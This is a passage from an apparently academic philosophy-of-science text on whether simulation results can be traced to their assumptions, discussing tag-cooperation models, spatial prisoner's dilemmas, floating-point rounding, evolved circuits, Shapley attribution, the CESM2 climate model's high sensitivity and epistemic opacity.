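Artefacts also limit what we can learn by tracing a result to the model. The modeller with the square grid can trace her result to the shape of the cells, but she learns nothing from this about the people the agents were supposed to represent.

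### Agents that could not refuse

Biologists and social scientists have long tried to explain why individuals help non-relatives. One common answer is reciprocity, in which helpers are helped in return by those they helped, or by third parties who know their reputation. In *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001) used a simulation to argue that cooperation can arise without reciprocity. Their simulated agents help others who resemble them in some arbitrary trait, as people might favour those with the same accent.

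Each of the 100 agents has a tag between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of at least 0. In each generation, every agent gets three chances to donate to another agent picked at random. It donates if the difference between their tags is no larger than its own tolerance. A donation lowers the donor's score by 0.1 and raises the recipient's by 1. The program then compares each agent's score with that of another random agent and gives the higher scorer an offspring. The offspring inherits its parent's tag and tolerance, but with probability 0.1 it gets a new random tag, and with probability 0.1 its tolerance moves slightly up or down. If the tolerance would fall below 0, the program sets it to 0.

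Agents with low tolerance have an advantage because they receive help from many others and give it to few. In a typical run, the donation rate fell from about 67% to 43% in the first 70 generations. Then a group with nearly identical tags grew to 75–80% of the population, and its members donated to one another. Such a group lasts until a less tolerant mutant with a similar tag exploits it. The mutant's descendants then take over, form a new group and donate to one another. Across 30 runs of 30,000 generations each, agents took 73.6% of their chances to donate.

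In 2002 the biologists Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt pointed out that agents with identical tags had to donate to each other, because the difference between their tags was 0 and no tolerance was below 0. This was the normal situation in the model, because ten generations after a group became dominant, on average 97% of its members had exactly the same tag. When Roberts and Sherratt allowed tolerance to go very slightly below 0, so that an agent could refuse everyone, the average donation rate fell to 1.48%.

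Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They first reproduced the model in two independent programs to be sure they understood it. They then changed one comparison, so that an agent donated only if the difference between the tags was strictly smaller than its tolerance. Agents with zero tolerance no longer had to help their own copies, and the donation rate was 0.0% in every setting they tried.

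They also tested whether similarity mattered. When they fixed everyone's tolerance at zero, so that only identical agents could help each other, the donation rate rose slightly, from 73.7% to 75.3%. When they added a little noise to the copying of tags, so that offspring resembled their parents but didn't match them exactly, the rate dropped to 4%. If agents had been cooperating because they were similar, the noise should have lowered the rate only slightly.

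Riolo and colleagues state the rule in their paper and note that when two agents with equal tags interact, one will donate to the other. They knew about the assumption but did not realise how much of the result depended on it, which makes the result an artefact in Galán and colleagues' sense. So an assumption can be stated openly and still be hard to identify as the cause of a result.

Edmonds and Hales also found an assumption that the original paper had left out. The paper says that the agent with the higher score gets the offspring, but not what happens in a tie. When Edmonds and Hales settled ties at random, agents with two chances to donate per generation did so 42.6% of the time, compared with 4.3% in the original paper. Their result was close to the published figure, at 4.4%, only when the agent whose turn it was won every tie. With three or more chances, the tie rule made almost no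 difference.

Tolerance did matter under that tie rule, however. When Edmonds and Hales kept the rule and fixed tolerance at zero, the donation rate with three chances was 0.0%. This is probably because agents with unique tags never donate, so they all score zero and every comparison is a tie. Each agent then leaves exactly one offspring, so no group of copies can form. Tolerance may have been needed to start the first group, even though it did little afterwards.

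In reply to Roberts and Sherratt, Riolo and colleagues argued that they had not built cooperation into their model, since donation remained rare when agents had few chances to donate or when donors had to give up too much. They also found that cooperation could return if mutations were less biased towards producing agents that never donate. These findings show that forced donation between copies does not guarantee cooperation, and that other assumptions can sometimes replace it. But they also make the original result depend on how often such agents appear, and the original model assumed that they never do. Axelrod (2005) later described the result more cautiously, saying that tags can support cooperation if agents are assumed to favour those similar to them. Tags alone might not be enough without that existing bias.

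### Updating everyone at once

The results of another well-known simulation of cooperation depended on when its players changed their behaviour. The mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Robert May published it in *Nature* in 1992. Every site on a square grid contains a player that either always cooperates or always defects. In each round, every player plays a prisoner's dilemma with its eight neighbours and with itself. Two cooperators get 1 point each, a defector gets *T* points from a cooperator, where *T* is between 1 and 2, and every other payoff is 0. Each site then goes to the highest scorer among its current occupant and the eight neighbours.

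If everybody played everybody else, defectors would take over. As the review *Evolutionary games on graphs* explains, Nowak and May showed that local interaction on a grid could sustain cooperation indefinitely. Cooperators survived in clusters, where they earned enough from each other to withstand the defectors around them. For some values of *T*, a single defector in the middle of a field of cooperators grew into an intricate, symmetrical pattern.

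In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance repeated the single-defector run on a 99 × 99 grid. When all the players updated together, the grid after 217 generations showed the same pattern Nowak and May had found. When the players updated one at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations. The same thing happened whenever the run started with at least one defector. Huberman and Glance argued that real societies seldom have a global clock that makes everyone act at once, so the original simulation was a poor guide to them.

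Some arithmetic shows part of the reason that timing matters. The single-defector pattern requires *T* to be between 1.8 and 2. Imagine a long, straight border between cooperators and defectors:

- A defector on the border has three cooperating neighbours and scores 3*T*, which is less than 6. A cooperator on the border has three defecting neighbours and scores exactly 6, including the point from playing itself. If all the players update together, every defector on the border becomes a cooperator, and the border moves one row into the defectors' territory.
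- If only one defector changes, the new cooperator stands alone in a row of defectors. The defectors on either side of it now have four cooperating neighbours and score 4*T*, which is more than 7.2. No cooperator near it scores more than 7. If its turn comes again before anything else changes, it goes back to defecting.
- Defectors don't need to move together. One at a corner of their territory has five cooperating neighbours and scores 5*T*, which is more than 9. That beats even a cooperator surrounded entirely by cooperators.

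Cooperators can therefore lose ground they would have held if they had all updated at the same time. The arithmetic also suggests that the order of updating should matter less when *T* is below 1.8, because a defector at a corner can no longer beat a cooperator with no defecting neighbours.

Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May (1994), in *Spatial games and the maintenance of cooperation*, defended the broader conclusion. They found that cooperators could still survive with continuous time, irregular arrangements of players and an element of chance in who takes over a site. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, point out that Huberman and Glance had shown the collapse for only one value of *T*. Later work on the prisoner's dilemma mostly supported Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May.

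However, Roca and colleagues ran systematic simulations and found that the benefit of the grid was much less robust than its defenders thought, because it depended on how players imitate each other. In Nowak and May's model, players always copy their most successful neighbour, but in other models they may compare themselves with one random neighbour and copy it only with some probability. The argument about timing had focused on one accessory assumption, while much of the result depended on another, the imitation rule.

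Researchers therefore have to say which result they are tracing. *On Long-Term Species Coexistence in Five-Species Evolutionary Spatial Cyclic Games* (2024) calls the moving fractal patterns "simple artefacts" of simultaneous updating. Huberman and Glance's simulations support this, but they give much weaker grounds for calling the survival of cooperation an artefact too.

Updating one player at a time is also an assumption. According to *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates* (2009), it is hard to say in general whether this is more natural than updating all the players together, and models of traffic are more realistic when all the cars update together. Huberman and Glance found that cooperation returned if players acted on out-of-date scores, and that longer delays produced more of it. A model can also update only some of the players at each step. *A guided tour of asynchronous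 cellular automata* (2014) describes work by Grilo and Correia in which a small change in the degree of synchrony could abruptly change the amount of cooperation. A modeller can't leave timing out, because the program has to update the players in some order.

### The order of a sum

Programs also have to fix an order when they add numbers. On paper, the order doesn't change the sum. In the double-precision format that most scientific programs use, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

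This happens because the computer stores these numbers in binary and keeps only 53 significant digits. The number 0.1 has no finite binary form, just as a third has no finite decimal form, so the computer rounds it and then rounds again after each addition. In the first sum, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly more than 0.3, and the excess remains in the final result. In the second, 0.2 + 0.3 rounds to exactly 0.5, and adding 0.1 gives the closest number to 0.6 that the computer can store. Galán and colleagues give the related example of 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2, which comes out slightly below zero. They count this as an error only if the programmer wanted ordinary arithmetic, since the computer is following its own standard correctly.

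A difference in the sixteenth decimal place can matter because programs often test whether two numbers are equal or which is larger. In the tag model, an agent that receives one donation and makes three should score 0.7. If the program updates the score after each donation, the agent gets 0.7000000000000001 when it receives its donation first and 0.7 when it receives it last. One agent can then outscore another that it should have tied with, and Edmonds and Hales had found that the treatment of ties could change the donation rate tenfold. Rounding may have had no noticeable effect on their averages, since ties between agents that neither gave nor received anything are still exact. But nobody could establish this from the published rules alone.

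The programmer doesn't always choose the order in which a program adds numbers. Some settings let the compiler rearrange a sum to make it faster. When many processors share a long sum, the order may depend on which of them finishes first, so the same program can give slightly different results from the same inputs on the same machine. The output then also depends on the exact timing of the processors during that run.

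The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered in 1961 how much a small numerical difference can matter. To re-examine part of a simulated weather record, he restarted the model with numbers typed in from an earlier printout. The new run should have repeated the old one, but within two simulated months the two had nothing in common. Lorenz first suspected a faulty vacuum tube, then realised that the computer stored six decimal places but printed only three. He had typed 0.506, for example, instead of 0.506127. The difference had roughly doubled every four simulated days.

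Lorenz found the cause quickly because he could compare two runs, which differed first in the last decimal place. His assumption that three decimal places were enough was also easy to state once he noticed it. The greater precision of a modern computer would only postpone the problem. If errors kept doubling every four days, a difference in the last binary digit would take about seven months to grow as large as the simulated weather values.

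### Evolved programs and an evolved circuit

Programs that imitate evolution are especially good at exposing accessory assumptions. They test huge numbers of candidate solutions, then keep and vary the ones that score highest, so any quirk of the simulation that raises the score is likely to spread. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2020) collects cases of this kind, including the Avida one.

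Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to swim, and some of them gained speed by twitching in a way that exploited small errors in the numerical method that calculated their movements. Robert Feldt was evolving a system to brake aircraft as they landed. Some solutions applied a force too large for the program to store, so it registered as zero and earned a perfect score for gentle braking. In another case, programs played noughts and crosses on an unlimited board, and one won by playing moves extremely far away. Its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent a board that large, and crashed.

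These results were surprising but had simple explanations once somebody found them. They are consistent with Morgan's claim, since anyone with the same program and a similar computer could reproduce them. But some of the assumptions responsible, such as how rounding errors accumulate in a simulation of swimming, were far from anything the researchers thought of as their model.

Adrian Thompson's experiment at the University of Sussex in the 1990s is harder to classify. He wanted to evolve a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose connections can be changed by loading a string of bits, and gave the circuit 100 of its logic cells and no clock. He loaded each candidate onto a real chip and measured what it did, rather than simulating it. After a few thousand generations, he had a circuit that performed the task almost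 perfectly.

Some of the cells that Thompson's circuit needed had no wired connection to its output. The circuit worked less well when he disabled them, so they must have been influencing the rest of it in some other way, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic effects. It also worked less well when he loaded the same bits into a different part of the chip. The circuit depended on physical properties of one patch of silicon, which its digital description did not include.

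Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, later tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces its own regular signal. One of their successful circuits turned out to be a radio that was picking up and amplifying signals from a nearby computer. Part of what determined the output was therefore outside the device.

### A version of the claim that could be false

If "assumption" means whatever determined the output, then a model's assumptions determine its output by definition, and no result could count against Morgan's claim. When the published rules don't explain a result, a defender of the claim could always look for the cause in the code, then in the compiler, the timing of the processors, the chips or another computer nearby.

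The same definition would make experimental results traceable too. The participants' bargaining habits helped set the prices in Chamberlin's market, but nobody would call those habits Chamberlin's assumptions, because he had not specified them and could not have. Morgan's contrast between models and experiments therefore requires a narrower meaning of "assumption" that excludes at least some of the things that affect a result.

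Thompson's chip suggests one test for what counts as built in. Someone writes down everything about a run that can be specified, including the rules, starting state, code, compiler, number format and random seed, and a stranger uses this specification to repeat the run on a different working computer. If the output is the same, the specification includes everything that made a difference. Most ordinary simulations should pass, because engineers design digital hardware so that small physical differences between chips don't turn a 0 into a 1. A program that shares sums among processors will pass only if its specification also fixes the order of addition. Thompson's circuit and Chamberlin's market both fail. On this reading, Morgan's claim could have been false but is usually true of simulations, and it preserves a difference between simulations and experiments.

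It does not show which part of the specification matters, though, and the list may run to millions of lines of code. Readers of a simulation paper normally rely on a much stronger claim, that the result follows from what the paper describes. This was false for the tag model when agents had two chances to donate, because the result depended on a tie rule that the paper left out.

An even stronger claim is that the result follows from the core assumptions, whatever accessory ones the modeller adds to make the program run. This independence makes a model informative about the world, and other researchers can test for it by keeping the core assumptions and changing the rest. The claim fails for cooperation between agents that are merely similar, and for Nowak and May's patterns.

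Morgan's sentence also suggests that whoever builds a model can find out which of its assumptions produced a surprising result. Lorenz did this on his own, but Riolo and colleagues needed outsiders to show them the importance of a rule they had written. Cases like these can't show how often such searches succeed, because researchers who give up looking for the cause of a surprise usually have nothing to publish.

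## Dividing responsibility among many interacting assumptions

Sometimes no single assumption is responsible for a surprising result. In Riolo and colleagues' tag model, for example, the effect of the tie rule depended on how many chances agents had to donate. When assumptions interact like this, an investigator may be unable to say how much of a result each one produced, even knowing how every possible change to the assumptions would affect it.

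### Two changes and four runs

Suppose a model gives an output of 3.0. A modeller makes two changes, A and B, and the output rises to 5.2. To find out how much of the increase comes from each change, she also runs the model with A alone and with B alone.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| With A | 3.4 | 5.2 |

If she adds A first, A raises the output by 0.4 and B then raises it by another 1.8. If she adds B first, B raises it by 0.6 and A then raises it by another 1.6. Both calculations are correct and add up to the full 2.2, but B looks more than four times as important as A in the first and less than half as important in the second.

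They disagree about 1.2 of the increase. A alone adds 0.4 and B alone adds 0.6, while the other 1.2 appears only when both changes are present. Similarly, a farmer who extends a rectangular field to the east and to the north gains a strip along each of those sides and a new plot in the corner. The corner is part of his field only because he did both, and a survey could not show which extension it belongs to.

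In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a group's winnings among its members, and researchers have since used it to divide credit among a model's inputs. The rule averages what each member adds over every order in which the members could join. A adds 0.4 if it comes first and 1.6 if it comes second, so its share is 1.0. B adds 0.6 if it comes first and 1.8 if it comes second, so its share is 1.2. The rule therefore credits each change with what it adds alone, plus half of the remaining 1.2.

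Shapley proved that no other rule meets all of these conditions:

- The shares add up to the total.
- A member who never makes any difference gets nothing.
- Two members who would make the same difference to any group get the same share.
- If the group plays two games, each member's share of the combined winnings is the sum of their shares in each.

These conditions suit players with an equal claim to a prize, but a modeller may have reason to treat her changes unequally. If A had been in the model for years and B was added last month, she would naturally say that B raised the output by 1.8.

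The shares also depend on how she counts the changes. Suppose B consists of two edits to the code, and neither has any effect without the other. If she treats them as separate changes, three changes share the 1.2 equally. A's share falls from 1.0 to 0.8 and each edit in B gets 0.7, although the model and its outputs are the same as before.

The number of model runs also grows quickly. With *k* assumptions that are either on or off, there are 2^*k* combinations, and Shapley's rule may need a run for each. That means up to four runs for two assumptions, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Researchers can estimate the shares from a random sample of orders, but they still need many runs, and even more if the assumptions are numbers that can take many values.

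The four runs in the table show what the output would be without A, both with and without B. The modeller still has to choose a rule for deciding how much of the output is due to A. Further runs wouldn't help, because she already knows how the model responds to every combination of A and B. An output can therefore follow completely from a set of assumptions even though part of it can't be attributed to any one of them.

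### Lenhard and Winsberg's holism

Climate models contain far more than two assumptions. A general circulation model, which simulates the large-scale movements of the atmosphere and ocean, has several million lines of code, as Jebeile and Crucifix (2020) note in *Multi model ensembles in climate science*. Modellers divide the code into modules for the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice. Each module contains many schemes, formulas that represent processes too small for the model's grid to capture, such as cloud formation.

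In 2010 Lenhard, who had written about the gold nanowire, and the philosopher Eric Winsberg argued that these parts depend on each other too heavily for scientists to attribute a model's failures to any one of them. They called this a form of confirmation holism, the view that a failed prediction shows only that at least one assumption in a bundle is wrong, not which one.

*Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* (O'Loughlin 2023) starts from what Lenhard and Winsberg call fuzzy modularity, meaning that a climate model's modules influence each other throughout a run. The simulated climate therefore comes from their interaction, not from adding up separate results. If a new cloud scheme changes the output, the change might come from how the scheme interacts with the chemistry, the vegetation or several other parts. Modellers also develop and test each new part inside the existing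 model, so its design reflects the parts already there.

Many parts are also kludges, a programmers' word for clumsy patches that work for reasons nobody fully understands. A modeller adds a kludge because it improves the whole model's performance at the time, but it may stop helping when something else changes. Parts added later may depend on it, which makes it hard to remove. Lenhard and Winsberg call this generative entrenchment, a term they borrow from the philosopher William Wimsatt.

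Lenhard and Winsberg's remaining evidence is the history of the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project, which began in 1989. Modelling groups ran their models under the same conditions to compare the results, and the organisers hoped to trace each model's strengths and weaknesses to its components. In a 1998 review, the organisers conceded that some errors remained unexplained. Lenhard and Winsberg say that the aim of tracing performance to components had almost disappeared from the plans for a later project. They conclude that climate scientists lack "analytic understanding", the ability to identify how much each part contributes to a model's successes and failures.

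O'Loughlin replies that this evidence doesn't match the argument. Fuzzy modularity, kludges and entrenchment are supposed to be features of individual models, but the failures come from comparisons between many models. The 1989 project involved 31 groups, whose models differed in many unplanned ways. No one knew all the models well or could rerun them hundreds of times. Scientists might fail to explain why the models' results differed even if each group understood its own model perfectly. O'Loughlin also doubts that old code is as entrenched as Lenhard and Winsberg suggest, because modelling groups sometimes rewrite large parts of it.

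Scientists in the same project did trace some errors. Peter Gleckler and colleagues calculated how much heat the oceans would have to carry in 15 of the models, and found that in some of them heat flowed north, the wrong direction, across much of the southern hemisphere. They suspected the clouds, because earlier work had shown that models differed in how their clouds affected sunlight and heat. When they replaced the models' cloud effects with values based on observations, the heat no longer flowed the wrong way. This was a real test of their suspicion, since the direction might not have changed. But it only suggested that clouds in general were responsible, because it didn't examine the cloud scheme in each model.

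Another study shows why scientists need to test their suspicions. Sengupta and Boyle compared four models developed from the same code. Three of them used the same scheme for convective clouds, which form in rising air, but these three did not make similar errors. Differences in how the models represented land and radiation seemed to matter more.

O'Loughlin lists several other authors who have answered Lenhard and Winsberg with examples of successful diagnosis, including Lenhard himself, in a 2019 article with Martin Carrier. He also points out that Lenhard and Winsberg admitted from the start that scientists had traced some errors. These diagnoses are inconsistent with the radical claim that nobody can ever say where a model's failures come from. A holist could fall back on the word "extent" and ask whether the clouds were 100% or only 50% to blame. O'Loughlin objects that a holist could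 ask this about any diagnosis, so no evidence could count against the view.

The invented example supports his objection. Its model contains no kludges or old code, but nobody can say what percentage of the increase is due to A without first choosing how to divide the 1.2. If analytic understanding requires a percentage that doesn't depend on such a choice, scientists lack that understanding for almost any model whose parts interact, mostly for reasons other than complexity. If they may use a rule such as Shapley's, the main obstacle is the number of runs. Lenhard and Winsberg's premises still matter, because strong interactions rule out the shortcuts modellers can take when parts hardly interact.

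In 1979 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a "first law of climate modeling", that anyone who wants to understand cause and effect should change no more than one thing in a model at a time. This shows what each change does to the model as it stands, but it can miss much of the changes' combined effect. A modeller who followed the rule from the baseline in the invented example would find increases of 0.4 and 0.6, together less than half of the total.

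### A climate model that ran too hot

The Community Earth System Model, built at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado, gives a better test than comparisons between dozens of models, because its builders could rerun it as they liked. The surprising output was its equilibrium climate sensitivity, the rise in average surface temperature that eventually follows a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Snider (2019) reports in *NCAR's new climate model is running hot* that for decades climate models had given values between about 1.5 and 4.5°C. Earlier versions of NCAR's model gave between 2.0 and 4.0°C, but version 2 (CESM2), released in 2018, gave more than 5°C. Modellers don't set sensitivity as a parameter, so they had no single number to check.

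In 2019 Andrew Gettelman and colleagues attributed the increase over the previous version to changes in how the atmosphere module handled clouds, turbulence, convection and ice formation. They also pointed to a change in how aerosols, tiny airborne particles, affect clouds. Modellers had made this change to match the simulation to twentieth-century temperatures. O'Loughlin describes another search at the centre, in which scientists ran their model nearly 300 times to find out why it became too warm with new emissions data. They concluded that the parts that simulate clouds were the primary cause.

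But it wasn't clear that the high sensitivity was an error. CESM2 represented clouds over the Southern Ocean more realistically than its predecessor, with more liquid water and less ice. When a planet warms, some cloud ice turns into liquid droplets, which reflect more sunlight and so reduce the warming. A model that starts with too much ice exaggerates this effect, so correcting the amount of ice should make the model more sensitive. In *Fixing High-ECS Models*, Castillo Brache (2022) asks how a model with more realistic parts could give a less realistic result.

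CESM2 reproduced twentieth-century warming well, but this could not settle the matter, because a model that exaggerates both the cooling from aerosols and the warming from greenhouse gases may still get the total about right. Researchers therefore tested the model on the Last Glacial Maximum, about 21,000 years ago, when the two errors would not cancel. The planet was then about 5.6°C colder than before industrialisation, with a likely error of a little over 1°C either way. Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model*, found that CESM2 made it more than 11°C colder. They traced the excess cooling to the way the clouds' reflection of sunlight responded to temperature, and concluded that the model's sensitivity was too high.

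In 2022 the group looked for the responsible parts by putting older schemes back into the new atmosphere module one at a time. They used a coarser grid to save computing time, which gave a sensitivity of 6.1°C. They also tested two changes to the microphysics scheme, which calculates how cloud droplets, ice crystals, rain and snow form and grow. One removed a limit on the number of ice crystals, and the other shortened the scheme's time step.

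| Atmosphere module | Warming from doubled CO₂ (°C) | Ice-age cooling after 100 simulated years (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| New | 6.1 | 9.0 |
| Old | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| New, with old ice-formation scheme | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| New, with old microphysics scheme | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| New, with old turbulence scheme | 6.2 | 8.9 |
| New, without crystal limit | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| New, with shorter time step | 4.8 | 8.2 |
| New, with both of these changes | 4.0 | 6.4 |

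The new turbulence scheme seems to have made little difference to the sensitivity. But restoring the old ice-formation scheme removed 2.3°C of it, and restoring the old microphysics scheme removed 1.8°C. These reductions add up to 4.1°C, although the old and new atmosphere modules differ by only 2.4°C, because either old scheme by itself was enough to remove most of the increase. In the invented example, by contrast, the separate effects of A and B added up to less than their combined effect.

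To divide the 2.4°C among the three schemes by Shapley's rule, the group would have needed results for eight combinations of old and new schemes. The table has at most five, since it includes no run with exactly two old schemes, and only four if the old module's other differences matter. The figure for the old turbulence scheme is also harder to interpret because, in the runs with doubled carbon dioxide, the researchers had to adjust another setting, which controls low clouds, to stop the model from drifting into a cold climate. Lenhard and Winsberg described this kind of dependence between parts.

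### The forgotten limit on ice crystals

Restoring an old scheme shows that something in the new one matters, but it doesn't identify which part. The limit on ice crystals was a more specific explanation. Modellers had added it to stop an earlier version of the microphysics scheme from producing far too many crystals. That version used a different method of forming ice and a time step three times as long. When they replaced the ice-formation scheme, they did not update the limit to allow for the new source of crystals. The new scheme could therefore add to the mass of ice in a cloud but not to the number of crystals, so the crystals became unnaturally large and fell out too quickly. Researchers studying Arctic clouds reported the problem.

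Removing the limit reduced the sensitivity from 6.1 to 5.0°C. The clouds now held more ice, and the group suggested that this had probably restored some of the damping effect of ice turning to liquid. But over the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere, the clouds now had roughly ten times as many ice crystals as real ones. The number fell to a more realistic level when the group cut the scheme's time step from 600 to 75 seconds, so the limit had been hiding an error caused by long time steps.

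The group ran all four combinations of these two changes, so we can apply Shapley's rule to real figures. Together the changes lowered the sensitivity by 2.1°C. Removing the limit accounts for 1.1°C of this if it comes first and 0.8°C if it comes second, an average of 0.95°C. The shorter time step accounts for 1.3°C if it comes first and 1.0°C if it comes second, an average of 1.15°C. The order matters much less than in the invented example, and both changes are important in either order.

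The same rule divides responsibility differently for the ice age. The two changes together reduced the cooling by 2.6°C, and the rule assigns 1.95°C of this to removing the limit and 0.65°C to the shorter time step. These figures are less certain, because many of the ice-age runs had not settled into a stable climate after 100 simulated years. When the researchers projected how far the cooling would eventually go, adding the shorter time step to a model without the limit reduced it by 1.0°C instead of 0.5°C. An assumption's share of responsibility therefore depends on the output in question, and even on when the modellers stop the run.

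The shorter time step lowered the sensitivity even when the limit was still in place, so most of its effect probably had nothing to do with the number of crystals. The group said that the exact reasons needed further research. Letting plants respond to the colder climate would have added more than 1°C of cooling to the ice-age simulation, but the researchers left this out because they didn't know how realistic the simulated response was.

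The group combined the two changes with some minor adjustments in a new version of the model. It has a sensitivity of about 4°C and still matches twentieth-century warming. Its ice age is 6.7°C colder than the pre-industrial climate, close to the limit of what the evidence allows. It simulates cloud cover better but matches the observed pattern of sunlight reflected by clouds slightly less well. As one of the adjustments, the group added a new, simpler limit on ice crystals to keep their number realistic in the stratosphere. They checked whether this limit affected the ice-age cooling and found no effect.

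More recently, Duffy, Simpson and colleagues (2025) were more cautious about the cause. In *Is the High ECS in CESM2 Degrading Transient Climate Change Projections*, they say that the high sensitivity may be partly due to the limit. They also found that neither the fixes nor the earlier changes between versions 1 and 2 had much effect on the simulated climate of the twentieth and twenty-first centuries, even in a high-emissions scenario. An error that distorts the simulation of an ice age can therefore have almost no effect on the forecasts that most people use the model for.

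### How far the case counts against holism

The case refutes the strongest version of holism, that scientists can never trace a climate model's failure to one of its parts. They found a limit in the code, had physical reasons for thinking it was wrong, and showed what happened when they removed it. They also had ice-age evidence that the modellers had not used to tune CESM2.

But Lenhard and Winsberg described the model's development rather well. The limit was a kludge that had made sense in an older version, survived a change to the scheme next to it and concealed another error. This history made the cause harder to find, but Lenhard and Winsberg were wrong to think it made the cause impossible to find. The model had been available for about four years before researchers reported the limit's effects, and those researchers had the old schemes, a well-known ice age for comparison and the support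 of a large research centre. One success under such good conditions doesn't show that most searches would succeed.

Castillo Brache raises a more serious doubt, that correcting the clouds may work only because other parts of the model compensate. If another module makes the model too cool, a cloud scheme that makes it slightly too warm will look correct. Replacing one part at a time can't rule this out, because every test includes all the other parts. Comparing the model with several climates makes this mistake less likely, since errors that cancel in one climate may not cancel in another.

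The swaps also explain only why the new atmosphere module gives 6.1°C instead of the old one's 3.7°C. They don't show which assumptions are responsible for the 3.7°C. Scientists can divide that figure among physical processes, such as the extra warming from water vapour or melting ice, but each process depends on many assumptions in the code. To divide it among the assumptions, they would have to specify what would replace each one. An old cloud scheme is an obvious substitute for a new one, but the conservation of energy has no obvious substitute.

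## Traces that no one can follow or shorten

Scientists traced CESM2's high sensitivity to its clouds by changing the model and running it again. They did not read a complete record of the computer's operations, because nobody could. A laptop that performs a billion operations a second performs 3.6 trillion in an hour. A person checking one every second, without sleeping, would need about 114,000 years to check them all.

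A million people could divide the record among themselves and check every step in about six weeks. But each would have seen only a millionth of the run, and probably none could say why it ended as it did. Morgan claimed only that people can trace a model's outcomes "in principle", so her defenders could reply that the length of the record doesn't matter. Whether they are right depends on what sort of investigator the phrase allows.

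### Unlimited time and memory

The usual name for this problem is epistemic opacity. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the parts that bear on whether she should accept the result. The process is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. A student can remove the first kind of opacity from a short program by reading it. Humphreys thinks that most simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce.

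Humphreys was replying to the philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had argued that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. They had imagined a future computer that could calculate all of a system's states in no time. The philosopher Manfred Stöckler had written that people could in principle work out anything in a simulation without a computer. Humphreys calls such suggestions a fantasy. He accepts arguments about ideal investigators when they show that some knowledge is impossible, since people can't know what even an ideal mind can't. But he doesn't accept that people could know something just because an ideal mind could. He says that human beings cannot see atoms even in principle, and he thinks it is equally wrong to say that they have unlimited memory and speed in principle.

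This is a good objection to Morgan if her "in principle" relies on such an investigator. It applies less to the models she mostly had in mind, which economists could often solve on paper. Humphreys himself notes that people ran the first versions of Schelling's segregation model by hand.

More time to follow a trace wouldn't always be enough to understand it. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water. Its owner would have a mountain of computer tape but no idea how to recognise turbulence or temperature in it, because the trace, though complete, would describe only molecules.

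### What a person would have to know

In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) objects that Humphreys never settles which elements of a run are relevant. A scientist who divides a run into a few large pieces may be able to learn the result of each one, in which case the run isn't opaque to her. If she divides it into single additions, she can't know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant.

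Beisbart also thinks the definition misses part of the problem. He imagines a super-scientist called Susan who knows and has checked every relevant computation in a simulation. Even with this complete trace, she may not understand the result. She may know that a variable rose above 1 at some step, and know the values of all the variables one step earlier, without grasping which of those values made it rise. She also can't necessarily say what would have happened if one computation had gone differently.

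He therefore defines opacity more broadly, as a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. A simulation is opaque to the extent that average scientists who had built it and run it for the first time would find it hard to know and understand why it produced its outcome.

Beisbart's example is HadCM3, a British climate model that predicted a rise in average sea level of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists can easily know, in a thin sense, why it gave this figure. The model started in a certain state and followed certain equations, and they have good evidence that the program solved these accurately enough. But to understand the figure, they would need to be able to work out how it would change if the model represented clouds differently, or what would have produced 0.32 metres instead. He takes this requirement from the philosopher Alison Hills, who holds that people understand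 why something is so only if they can reason about similar cases.

Scientists can change the cloud scheme and run the model again, but Beisbart argues that this still counts as difficult because it takes so much computing time. He cites a measurement in which one processor took about four hours to simulate a month with a low-resolution version of HadCM3. At that speed, the 110 years of the sea-level prediction would take about 220 days.

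But this answer makes opacity depend partly on how fast computers are. If the same run took a second, scientists could try thousands of variations and find out which assumptions mattered. They would then have attribution, but they might still have no explanation, like a person who had run every variant of Rule 90 without thinking of Pascal's triangle. Beisbart is right that Susan lacks something, but she lacks both attribution and explanation, and faster computers supply only attribution.

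*Simulation models as opaque thought experiments* describes simulations in a way that suits Susan's position. A model's consequences follow from its premises, as in any thought experiment, but not obviously. Morgan could accept this description, but she would have to add that somebody could always make the connection obvious, which doesn't follow from the description.

### Whose fault the opacity is

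In *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*, Julian Newman argues that simulations become opaque because their developers neglect good software engineering, not because of human limitations. The forgotten limit on ice crystals in CESM2 supports him, since a better record of why it was there might have led somebody to update it. However, Durán and Formanek point out in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that good engineering also creates opacity on purpose. Programmers hide the details of one part of a program from people working on another so that nobody has to think about everything at once. Tidy code also doesn't shorten a run, as Rule 90 shows.

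San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees and that scientists can reduce it. He considers a simple pendulum of length *L*, whose angle *θ* from the vertical obeys the equation

d²*θ*/d*t*² + (*g*/*L*) sin *θ* = 0,

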